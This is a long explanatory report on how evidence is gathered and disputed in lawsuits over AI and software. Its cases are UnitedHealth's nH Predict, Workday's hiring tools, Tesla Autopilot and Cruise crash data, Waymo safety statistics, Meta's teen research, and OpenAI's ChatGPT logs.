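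A better test would focus on patients who recovered more slowly than the software predicted. If medical directors regularly approved extra days for these patients, the directors were probably using their own judgment. If payment usually stopped near the projected date however slowly patients were recovering, the company's account would be hard to believe. The test requires the original projections, the therapists' progress notes, the dates of each review and the medical directors' decisions, including decisions to keep paying.

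The Senate figures cannot replace this test. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) cites the rise to 22.7% as evidence that UnitedHealth was refusing continued care that doctors considered necessary. But the subcommittee counted requests for approval made before care began, whereas UnitedHealth stopped paying for Lokken's care partway through his stay. The company says its medical directors never relied on nH Predict to deny prior authorization, and that coordinators stopped using it for any part of those reviews in May 2023.

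### What the Lokken records may settle

UnitedHealth has agreed to produce the number of notices it issued telling patients their coverage was ending, which would supply a denominator. It has also offered claims data and a sample of patient files. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered it to name the medical directors and care coordinators who decided to issue those notices for 300 patients. UnitedHealth had objected that naming everyone involved would mean identifying thousands of people.

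If independent physicians reviewed 300 randomly chosen denials, they could estimate the share that were wrong to within about six percentage points, far narrower than the range of 0.18% to 99.98%. But the order only gives the plaintiffs the employees' names and contact details, so that they can ask how the employees reached their decisions. It does not call for a medical review of the 300 cases, and it rejects the plaintiffs' request for documents on whether nH Predict met accepted standards of medical practice. Because only the contract claims remain, the plaintiffs could win without showing that any denial was medically wrong, and the case may end without anyone calculating an error rate.

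UnitedHealth wanted the first stage of discovery to address whether it used nH Predict in place of physicians. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused in its *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025), because the judge thought the facts about individual patients and the proposed class were too closely connected to separate. The plaintiffs' theory depends on a pattern that is difficult to see in eight patients' files.

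No court has yet allowed the case to proceed as a class action. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request class certification and set December 2027 as the earliest trial date. At a hearing in September 2026, the judge told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining deadlines, so the case could take longer. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley have asked the three insurers for more records after newer inspector general reports on post-acute denials, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*.

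### Job applicants and Workday

UnitedHealth owns naviHealth, so the records in Lokken's case belong to a single corporate group. In a lawsuit over hiring software, the provider and the deployers are separate companies. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023. He and three other named plaintiffs allege that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

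Anti-discrimination law mainly covers employers, so Workday argued that it was the wrong company to sue. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not recruit candidates. But the court found it plausible that employers had handed Workday some of their traditional work of rejecting and advancing applicants, which could make Workday their agent. In 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday called that decision procedural and based on "allegations, not evidence", according to The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case*.

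To support their claim against Workday, the plaintiffs need to know who applied for each job, how old they were, what the software recommended and whom the employer advanced. They could then compare selection rates for older and younger applicants, using the four-fifths rule or a more careful statistical test. Employers often don't ask for applicants' ages, so this information may be difficult to obtain, but an analyst can estimate age from graduation dates. Workday would need similar data to prove that its tools treat older applicants fairly.

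The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* asked Workday for "all applicant flow data" for several companies. Workday replied that it did not own the data and that handing them over might violate privacy laws (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled for Workday on this point. She found that the plaintiffs had not shown, as the discovery rules require, that Workday controlled its customers' applicant data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*).

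The Post Office said that the error log belonged to its provider, Fujitsu, and Workday takes the reverse position. The court has ordered Workday to identify the employers that use its tools, and the plaintiffs can still try to subpoena them. But the plaintiffs may then have to negotiate with many companies outside the lawsuit, each with data only on its own applicants and probably in its own format.

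Workday had also tested its software for bias. Beeler ruled that attorney–client privilege protected the test data, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The plaintiffs may run their own tests on the same applicants, but they would need the applicant data, which the other ruling left with the employers. If Workday keeps its tests secret, it can't easily tell a jury that they found no bias, because courts generally don't let a party rely on privileged material while withholding it from the other side.

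The list of employers may prove to be the most useful record the plaintiffs have won. Some companies use Workday to collect applications without switching on its AI screening features, and others switched the features on partway through the period. If older applicants did worse after an employer turned the features on, but not over the same months at similar employers that left them off, the software would be a likely cause.

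In late August 2026 the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) was still advising employers based on Beeler's May ruling. The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

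## Crash data from driver-assistance systems and driverless cars, 2016 to 2026

After a car crash, the evidence may be split between the wrecked car and the manufacturer's servers. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, turned on hit a truck in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. No commercial tool could read the car's data, so federal investigators had to rely on Tesla to decode it.

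### What a car records

Most new American cars have an *event data recorder*, which saves a few seconds of data when it senses a crash. Federal rules don't require carmakers to install one, but they specify what it must store, including the car's speed, throttle and braking in the five seconds before impact, how sharply its speed changed, and whether the airbags deployed. Many recorders also store steering. In December 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted a rule lengthening the pre-crash recording from five seconds to 20. Carmakers must ensure that a tool for reading the recorder is commercially available, and under a 2015 federal law the recorder's data belong to the car's owner or lessee.

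A standard recorder can show that nobody braked, but it may not show whether software was steering or what the cameras had detected. Cars with driver assistance may store that information in a separate computer and send it to the manufacturer. When a Tesla crashes, it sends the company data that include whether Autopilot was on, according to the engineer Philip Koopman in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025). No general rule specifies what these records must contain, and outsiders may be unable to read them without the manufacturer's help.

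### The missing snapshot in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla.

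According to the trial transcripts that Electrek (2025) describes, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot", including video and event recorder data, to Tesla's servers within about three minutes of the crash. Once the server confirmed receipt, the car marked its copy for deletion. This was standard practice at the time, according to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*, but it left Tesla with the only copy that anyone could easily open.

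Tesla repeatedly denied having the data. A Florida Highway Patrol investigator had asked for help at a Tesla service center, where a technician copied data onto a drive and told him the data was corrupted. By 2024 the plaintiffs were preparing for trial without the snapshot. As a last attempt, they got the car's computers from the Highway Patrol and hired greentheonly, a hacker known for recovering data from damaged Teslas.

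He warned them not to simply switch the computers on, because running them could overwrite deleted files. A computer often deletes a file by marking its space as free, so the contents survive until new data replace them. Working from an exact copy, he found the data within minutes, according to a Washington Post report quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling*. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

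Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the data were there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. Electrek accuses the company of deliberately withholding the data. The confirmation proves that Tesla's servers received the snapshot, but not that the people who denied having it knew they had it. If they didn't know, their mistake was still serious, because Tesla had designed the system that uploaded it. Rule 37(e) does not apply to recovered data, but the plaintiffs could still tell the jury how they had found the data.

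### What the snapshot showed

The recovered data showed that the system had detected the pedestrians, according to TechSpot's *Hacker's intervention exposes Tesla crash records, shifts legal precedent*. Autopilot registered a vehicle from roughly 170 feet and one pedestrian from roughly 116 feet, yet it still plotted a path through the parked Tahoe, according to Particle.news' *Tesla Hit With $243 Million Verdict After Hacker Recovers Deleted Autopilot Crash*.

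At 62 miles per hour, a car covers 170 feet in just under two seconds and needs roughly 160 feet to stop under hard braking on a dry road. Instant braking might therefore have barely prevented the crash, and braking a little later would still have reduced the force of the impact. Tesla blamed McGee, saying that he was not watching the road and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control.

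The plaintiffs mainly argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the kinds of road it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Neither argument depended on those two seconds. For the first, the only facts needed from the car are where it was and whether Autopilot was on. A crash log cannot show whether a reasonable company would have blocked Autopilot there, because that is a question about design.

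In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The missing data may have contributed to the punitive award, but jurors do not have to explain their reasons.

Tesla appealed, and in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026). If that limit applied to Tesla's $43 million share, the punitive award would fall to about $129 million. The appeal appears to be pending.

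### Cruise and the video

In the Key Largo case the two sides disputed whether the data existed, but Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, had video of its San Francisco crash from the start. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

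More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the day after the crash, according to lawyers Cruise later hired to investigate. The lawyers reported that staff tried to play the full video in several meetings, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but did not point out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it footage only up to the car's first stop, and that it learned of the rest from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

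Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and California's utilities regulator $112,500. It admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Those penalties were small for a General Motors subsidiary, but Cruise also lost its right to operate, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis that December.

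A written report does not depend on an internet connection, whatever happened to the connection in this case. The case shows why a regulator may need the original video as well as the company's description of it.

### What companies must report

Cruise had to file those reports under an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The order covers driverless cars and *Level 2* systems such as Autopilot, which steer and control speed but require the driver to pay attention. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, gives companies five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to a hospital, sets off an airbag or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For driverless systems, the five-day deadline also applies to a crash that leaves any vehicle needing a tow.

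Companies must report less serious driverless crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, if their car hit something, or if no other vehicle was involved. All these rules apply if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company must still report a crash if the driver took over at the last moment. The penalty for a late, incomplete or false report is up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

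The order does not require companies to report miles driven. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the reports as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare technologies. The agency declined to add mileage because that would increase the burden on companies, and said it could request the figures in an investigation. It also rejected independent verification, arguing that this would delay reports and that it already checks other sources, such as police reports and complaints.

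The number of reports can easily mislead without mileage. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. It found that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 16 driverless crashes in 2023 that a person would probably have reported to the police, and 47 in 2024. But Waymo drove more than four times as far in 2024, and its rate of these crashes fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles.

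Differences in monitoring further distort the counts. A company must report a crash after hearing about it from any source, so a carmaker whose vehicles upload crash data will learn of crashes that a competitor might miss. Some companies also confused driverless and Level 2 systems in earlier reports, and NHTSA is working with them to correct the errors.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

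Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, so outsiders can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the 3.77 for human drivers. The rate of crashes involving a serious injury or death was 95% lower. In September 2026, the company began expressing the results as crashes avoided, including 841 with injuries, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026).

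Waymo counts its own crashes from its reports to NHTSA, regardless of fault, and human drivers' crashes from police records for the same areas. It excludes freeways from the human figures. Because crash rates vary within a city, it gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower.

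Teoh and colleagues compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, rather than estimating how many human crashes went unreported. They included doubtful cases in Waymo's total. Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate, and its injury-crash rate was 81% lower.

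The table shows crashes involving an injury per million miles in the four cities that both analyses cover.

| | Waymo, by its own count | Human drivers, Waymo's benchmark | Waymo, IIHS count | Human drivers, IIHS benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0.00 | 1.42 |

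In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the adjustment for unreported crashes accounts for almost all of the difference between the two human benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark would still be more than three times as high as the IIHS benchmark after that adjustment, probably because IIHS used the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive. Waymo's approach seems fairer for a taxi service, but its result depends heavily on how it models those districts. Using the adjusted IIHS benchmark would shrink Waymo's advantage in San Francisco from 90% to about 64%.

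### Which human drivers to compare

The average human driver may also be the wrong standard. Human crash rates include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and a Streetsblog USA headline (2026) calls the human standard "way too low". Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody has reliable figures for how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Those are good reasons to use the average when asking whether robotaxis reduce crashes, but they do not show whether Waymo's cars are as safe as they reasonably could be.

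Robotaxis also often drive empty, so a crash may injure fewer people. In the IIHS study, nearly half of the driverless Waymo cars in crashes serious enough to report had nobody inside. Of the 31 crashes involving empty cars, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 involving occupied cars. Waymo's injury rate therefore partly reflects how often its cars are empty, not just better driving.

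Empty trips also add traffic. Nearly half of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 carried no passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If half of all its miles were empty, Waymo would have about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger. That is twice its published rate but about 64% below its human benchmark.

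The evidence is weaker for rare events. IIHS found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles, but only about one would be expected at the human rate. It also counted three crashes with cyclists, too few to tell whether Waymo's rate was higher or lower than the human one. Waymo's longer record includes nine cyclist injury crashes, compared with 65 expected from human drivers.

These results strongly contradict the claim that Waymo's cars have made the streets where they operate more dangerous. They do not apply to Waymo's competitors. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other companies do not provide the mileage needed to calculate their crash rates.

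A low average crash rate does not show who was at fault in a particular crash. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. To judge whether the car should have slowed down sooner, investigators need to know its speed, what its sensors detected and when it braked.

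## Social media companies' internal research, 2021 to 2026

Families, school districts and states claim that social media apps harm teenagers, partly because machine learning decides what they see. This is hard to prove. When a teenager becomes depressed after years of using Instagram, investigators have no single moment to examine, as they would in a car crash, and nobody can easily say how she would have felt without the app. Much of the evidence for these claims comes from research by Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook and was itself called Facebook until October 2021.

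Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs’ Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief for school districts suing Meta and other companies, describes how Meta ranks posts. An AI model uses signals such as how long someone has spent in one part of Instagram over the past 84 days to predict how that person will react to each post, for example how likely they are to share it. The software combines the predictions into a score and shows the highest-scoring post first. According to a Meta document cited in the brief, people spent 40% more time in the app each day after Facebook switched to a ranked feed. This is evidence that ranking changes how long people use the app, but not that it changes how they feel.

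### The leaked studies

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied. The documents included focus groups, diary studies and online surveys about Instagram and teenagers from 2019 and 2020, and larger surveys from 2021 that researchers had matched with records of what people saw in the app. The best-known slide had the headline "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

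The headline omitted that the one-in-three figure covered only girls who said they had body image issues, as Raychoudhury (2021) pointed out on the company's behalf in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*. Of those girls, 22% said Instagram made the issues better and 45.5% said it made no difference. The survey had 22,410 respondents, but researchers randomly assigned them different questions. According to Facebook's notes in *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, fewer than 150 teenage girls across six countries answered the ones about body image. Even if those girls were a random sample, the true share who would say Instagram made the issues worse could easily be anywhere from 25% to 40%.

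The Journal also reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 6% of Americans and 13% of Britons traced them to Instagram. Raychoudhury replied that this was about 1% of all the teenagers surveyed. Both figures are correct, and 1% of Instagram's teenage users would still be a very large number of people.

Raychoudhury mainly objected that the research did not measure causation. A girl may spend more time on Instagram because she is already unhappy, or blame it because she has heard that it is harmful. But Raychoudhury also used the girls' answers to argue that Instagram helps, since more of them said it made things better than worse on 11 of 12 issues. If teenagers can't reliably tell whether Instagram harmed them, they can't reliably tell whether it helped them either. The surveys are much better evidence of what the company's researchers had told their colleagues than of Instagram's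 effects on teenagers.

### The experiment on leaving Facebook

In late 2019 the company had already designed an experiment, Project Mercury, that could answer the objection. Researchers would ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month while a comparison group carried on as usual. The research firm Nielsen would help, and the researchers would combine surveys with the company's logs and data from people's phones. Random assignment makes unhappy people about equally common in both groups, so earlier unhappiness cannot explain a difference between them.

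In the researchers' pilot, participants who gave up Facebook for a week said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with other people, according to a September 2020 slide quoted by Lieff Cabraser. The quoted finding doesn't include the number of participants or the size of the improvement, so its strength is hard to judge. The company ended the project after the pilot.

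Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the pilot showed only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. He said the researchers had designed the study to overcome such expectations and stopped it because the pilot showed they had not succeeded, according to Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025). Such expectations are a real difficulty because people know whether they have quit Facebook, whereas a drug trial can give the comparison group a placebo.

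Some people inside the company doubted that expectations explained everything. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, asked whether it was "really possible to claim" that the whole effect came from media coverage and perception. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that a staff researcher insisted the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Stone accused the districts' lawyers of relying on "cherry-picked quotes".

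Meta could have reduced the problem by changing participants' feeds instead of asking them to leave, because they would have had less reason to expect a particular result. It had already compared ranked feeds with chronological ones to see which kept people in the app longer. A similar comparison that also measured mood would have tested the ranking itself. The company had reason to be wary of such experiments because it had faced a public outcry in 2014 after secretly altering the emotional content of users' feeds to see how they reacted.

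In December 2020, three months after the pilot, the company answered "No" to a written question from the US Senate about whether it could determine if increased use among teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression. The districts' lawyers call this a lie. In 2018 researchers had matched survey answers from 20,000 Facebook users with records of their activity, so the company knew how to look for such a correlation. The pilot is weaker evidence of a lie because it did not study teenage girls in particular.

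Later experiments found a similar but small effect. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* describes two large randomized trials before the 2020 US election. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for one week. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 and appeared to come from women under 25. The Facebook effect is roughly equivalent to 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Stone's point about expectations applies to these trials too.

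Some people can be seriously harmed even when the average effect is small. Researchers would see an average improvement of 0.041 standard deviations if about 4% of people improved by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed.

### The New Mexico and Los Angeles verdicts

In March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law. The $375 million penalty was for thousands of violations involving misleading statements and unfair business practices, not compensation for any child's illness, although CBS News' *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* describes the verdict as a finding that Meta harms children's mental health.

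Jurors saw many of Meta's internal messages and reports on child safety. Prosecutors gave them a checklist of what Meta allegedly knew and did not disclose, including how poorly it enforced its ban on users under 13, how common content about teen suicide was, and how its algorithms favored sensational or harmful posts. The internal records supported the claim that Meta knew about these problems. Jurors compared that knowledge with public statements by chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, Instagram head Adam Mosseri and safety head Antigone Davis to decide whether Meta had misled people. State investigators provided further evidence of danger by posing as children online and documenting the sexual solicitations they received.

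In August a judge, sitting without a jury, found that Meta had also created a public nuisance, the kind of claim that failed against the opioid distributors in Huntington. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million and adopt safety measures.

Unlike New Mexico, a 20-year-old woman identified as Kaley G.M. had to prove in her Los Angeles case that the apps had helped cause her own illness. She had used Instagram, YouTube and other sites for more than a decade. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for her depression and anxiety and awarded her $6 million.

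The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (2026) describes how one plaintiff's case and the federal lawsuits exposed embarrassing conversations inside the companies. In the chat that gave the article its title, one Meta researcher wrote "IG is a drug" and described users as "binging" on it. The researcher later testified that the comments were sarcastic, according to a Politico story summarized in Briefly's *Meta allegedly buried internal research on social media harms*. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the rest of the chat, which describes the effect as "undeniable" and "biological and psychological".

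Records like this can support the claim that a company knew of a risk and should have warned users or changed its design, but they cannot show what made Kaley ill. To decide the cause, jurors could draw on her history and on expert witnesses. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had let doctors and researchers testify about social media's effects on young users, over the companies' objection that these witnesses were unreliable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* (2025).

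The Los Angeles jury had to decide what was more likely than not for one person. Its verdict does not estimate how many teenagers the apps harm, and another jury could hear the same research and reach a different conclusion about a different teenager. The verdict also does not separate the effect of ranking from that of notifications, "like" counts or autoplaying videos. Meta and Google said they would appeal.

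### The settlement with the states

On 18 August 2026, a federal trial began in Oakland, California. Four states accused Meta of violating their consumer protection laws, and 29 accused it of illegally collecting data from children under 13. The states relied heavily on Meta's internal research and messages, which they obtained in discovery, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). Meta settled eight days after the trial began.

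News reports put the settlement at $16.7 billion to $18 billion, depending on which payments they included. The lowest figure, in Reuters' *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children* (2026), is the most Meta would pay for the claims at the center of the trial. Meta also agreed to pay $459 million for privacy claims involving Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that had collected data on millions of Facebook users, which brings the total to about $17.1 billion. Another $75 million in legal fees and up to $1 billion for Texas raise it to about $18.2 billion.

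Only $12.19 billion of the $17.1 billion is guaranteed, and Meta would pay it over ten years, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). The rest depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar restrictions and making their own payments. *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the deal covers 48 states and Washington, D.C. The two exceptions are New Mexico, which had already won its case, and Florida, whose attorney general thought the terms were too lenient.

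Meta denied wrongdoing, and the jury never decided whether the company had deceived anyone. The four states needed to match specific public statements with what Meta knew when it made them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment*, Meta conceded at a hearing in April that neither side had identified those statements for the court, and the court told the states to do so before trial.

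Comparing a company's public statements with its internal research can be difficult even with the internal records. The school districts' lawyers cite a 2018 study of 20,000 Facebook users, in which researchers classed 3.1% as having severe "problematic use" and another 55% as having a mild form. In published research, the company gave 3.1% as an "upper bound" on problematic use. That figure was about right if only severe cases count, but far too low if mild cases count too. A jury would have to decide what an ordinary reader would have understood by "problematic use".

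As with the opioid distributors, the size of the payment does not settle the question. Meta calculated that it could face penalties of up to $1.4 trillion, while the states suggested about $200 billion. The guaranteed payment is about 6% of the states' figure.

### When studying harm creates evidence

During Project Mercury, a Meta employee worried that if the results were bad and leaked, the company would look like tobacco companies "doing research and knowing cigs were bad". A company that finds harm must either fix it, which may cost money, or leave a record that it knew and did nothing. It can avoid both by not doing the research. Safety research also tends to produce documents that look worse than the overall evidence. Raychoudhury wrote that the Instagram slides highlighted the worst results because researchers wanted to find things to improve.

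Tobacco companies had routed sensitive research through their lawyers, and the District of Columbia accused Meta's lawyers of interfering with research too. Its evidence was four internal conversations from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already facing the federal lawsuits. Meta had handed them over, then demanded them back as privileged. Judge Yvonne Williams read them and rejected that claim in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, issued in October 2025. In two of the conversations, researchers passed on legal advice to remove material showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use it. A third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health.

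Williams applied the crime-fraud exception and ordered Meta to produce the documents. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had followed its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability, but did not decide whether it had. Meta responded that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. In July 2026 an appeals court let her order stand because it found no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026). That standard is hard to meet, so the appeals judges did not necessarily agree with her.

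A federal court in California reached the opposite result on the same four documents and upheld the privilege (Berman, 2026, *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*). It found that staff had discussed some changes without making them, and that Meta had kept the earlier versions of anything they did change. The court ordered Meta to produce those versions so that the plaintiffs could see every edit. It warned that its reasoning would not hold if the earlier versions did not exist.

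Comparing versions of a study is a good way to find out what someone removed, but it is much less useful if a lawyer persuades researchers to ask a safer question before they collect data, or not to start the study. The only evidence may then be the conversation with the lawyer, which the federal court kept secret. In August 2026 the judge in the Oakland case ruled that Meta could not broadly use privilege to stop a former employee from testifying that its lawyers had interfered with his research. "Lawyers who give business advice cannot shield business advice even when it involves risk," she said, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight*. But she found some of the communications privileged and questioned whether his testimony was relevant.

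It is unclear how much research the fear of lawsuits has prevented, because nobody can count the studies that employees never proposed. After the 2021 leak, Meta surveyed more than 1,000 mental health clinicians, began a study of 4,000 American teenagers, and surveyed 30,000 teenagers and 30,000 adults in 12 countries. But the study of American teenagers started only after a legal dispute that reached senior leadership, and one employee objected to its acronym, MYST, because it would sound more interesting "when/if it leaks".

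One possible remedy is to keep internal safety research out of court. American law already has similar protections in other areas. The federal rules of evidence generally bar claimants from using a repair made after an accident to prove that the owner had been negligent, partly because owners might otherwise put off repairs. A 2005 law protects analyses of medical errors that hospitals send to patient safety organizations, but not the patients' medical records. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce have defended a narrower protection, for lawyers' advice about research. Their brief against Williams's order, *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, cites a guide for corporate lawyers on how to avoid creating damaging internal documents.

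Full protection would have serious drawbacks. A company could hide any damaging study by labeling it safety research, and outsiders often cannot repeat the work because they lack the company's logs. Parents and legislators might never have learned of the 2019 surveys. Secrecy also would not give a company a reason to act on what it found.

In a negligence case, a claimant can argue that the company *should* have known of a danger, so failing to study an obvious risk may itself count against it. A company has more to gain from not studying the risk when the claim is fraud, which requires intent. A sensible compromise might protect researchers' candid comments and proposals if the company promptly gives its data and results to a regulator or independent researchers. Courts would lose some revealing emails, but claimants would get the evidence they need most to prove causation.

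The settlement requires an independent auditor to assess how well Meta's new safety features work. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified in Oakland, objects that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm". If he is right, Meta could meet its targets and still miss the harms that teenagers report. A law that specified which harms companies must measure would take that choice away from them.

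## The dispute over keeping and searching ChatGPT's logs, 2023 to 2026

Much of the evidence about Instagram came from studies by Meta's own researchers. The New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, had to start with raw conversation logs instead. It alleges that OpenAI copied millions of its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT, that ChatGPT repeats some of them to users, and that ChatGPT takes readers away from the newspaper's website. Finding out how often ChatGPT repeats articles requires searching tens of billions of conversations, some of which OpenAI no longer has.

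The Daily News, Ziff Davis and other publishers brought similar cases, which a federal court in Manhattan is handling together. District Judge Sidney Stein presides, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rules on most disputes over evidence. Both sides use the word *regurgitation* for output that repeats a model's training text word for word. Since 2023 ChatGPT has also been able to fetch articles from the web while answering a question, so it could copy them that way too.

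### The order to keep deleted chats

OpenAI keeps conversations searchable for about 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage, according to a July 2026 motion by the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026). In January 2025, the publishers asked Wang to make OpenAI keep the logs that contained their articles. OpenAI replied that it had no way to identify those logs. On 13 May 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the logs it would otherwise delete from then on, including chats that users had asked it to erase.

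OpenAI objected that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add nothing. That follows only if deleted chats resemble the rest. In *Order*, issued three days later, Wang (2025) described a hypothetical user who had found a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to delete everything. She left the requirement in place, but invited both sides to propose limits on it or a way to test whether deleted chats were different. Stein also rejected OpenAI's objections, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*.

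The blanket requirement lasted about four and a half months. The two sides agreed to end it, and Wang released OpenAI from keeping newly deleted chats after 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved and continue saving data from accounts the publishers had identified. Wang's order could not restore chats that OpenAI had erased in the 16 months between the Times's lawsuit and the order.

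### A sample of 20 million conversations

Nobody can read tens of billions of conversations, so the two sides negotiated over a sample. If every conversation is equally likely to be selected, the rate of copying in the sample is a fair estimate of the overall rate. The publishers asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a start.

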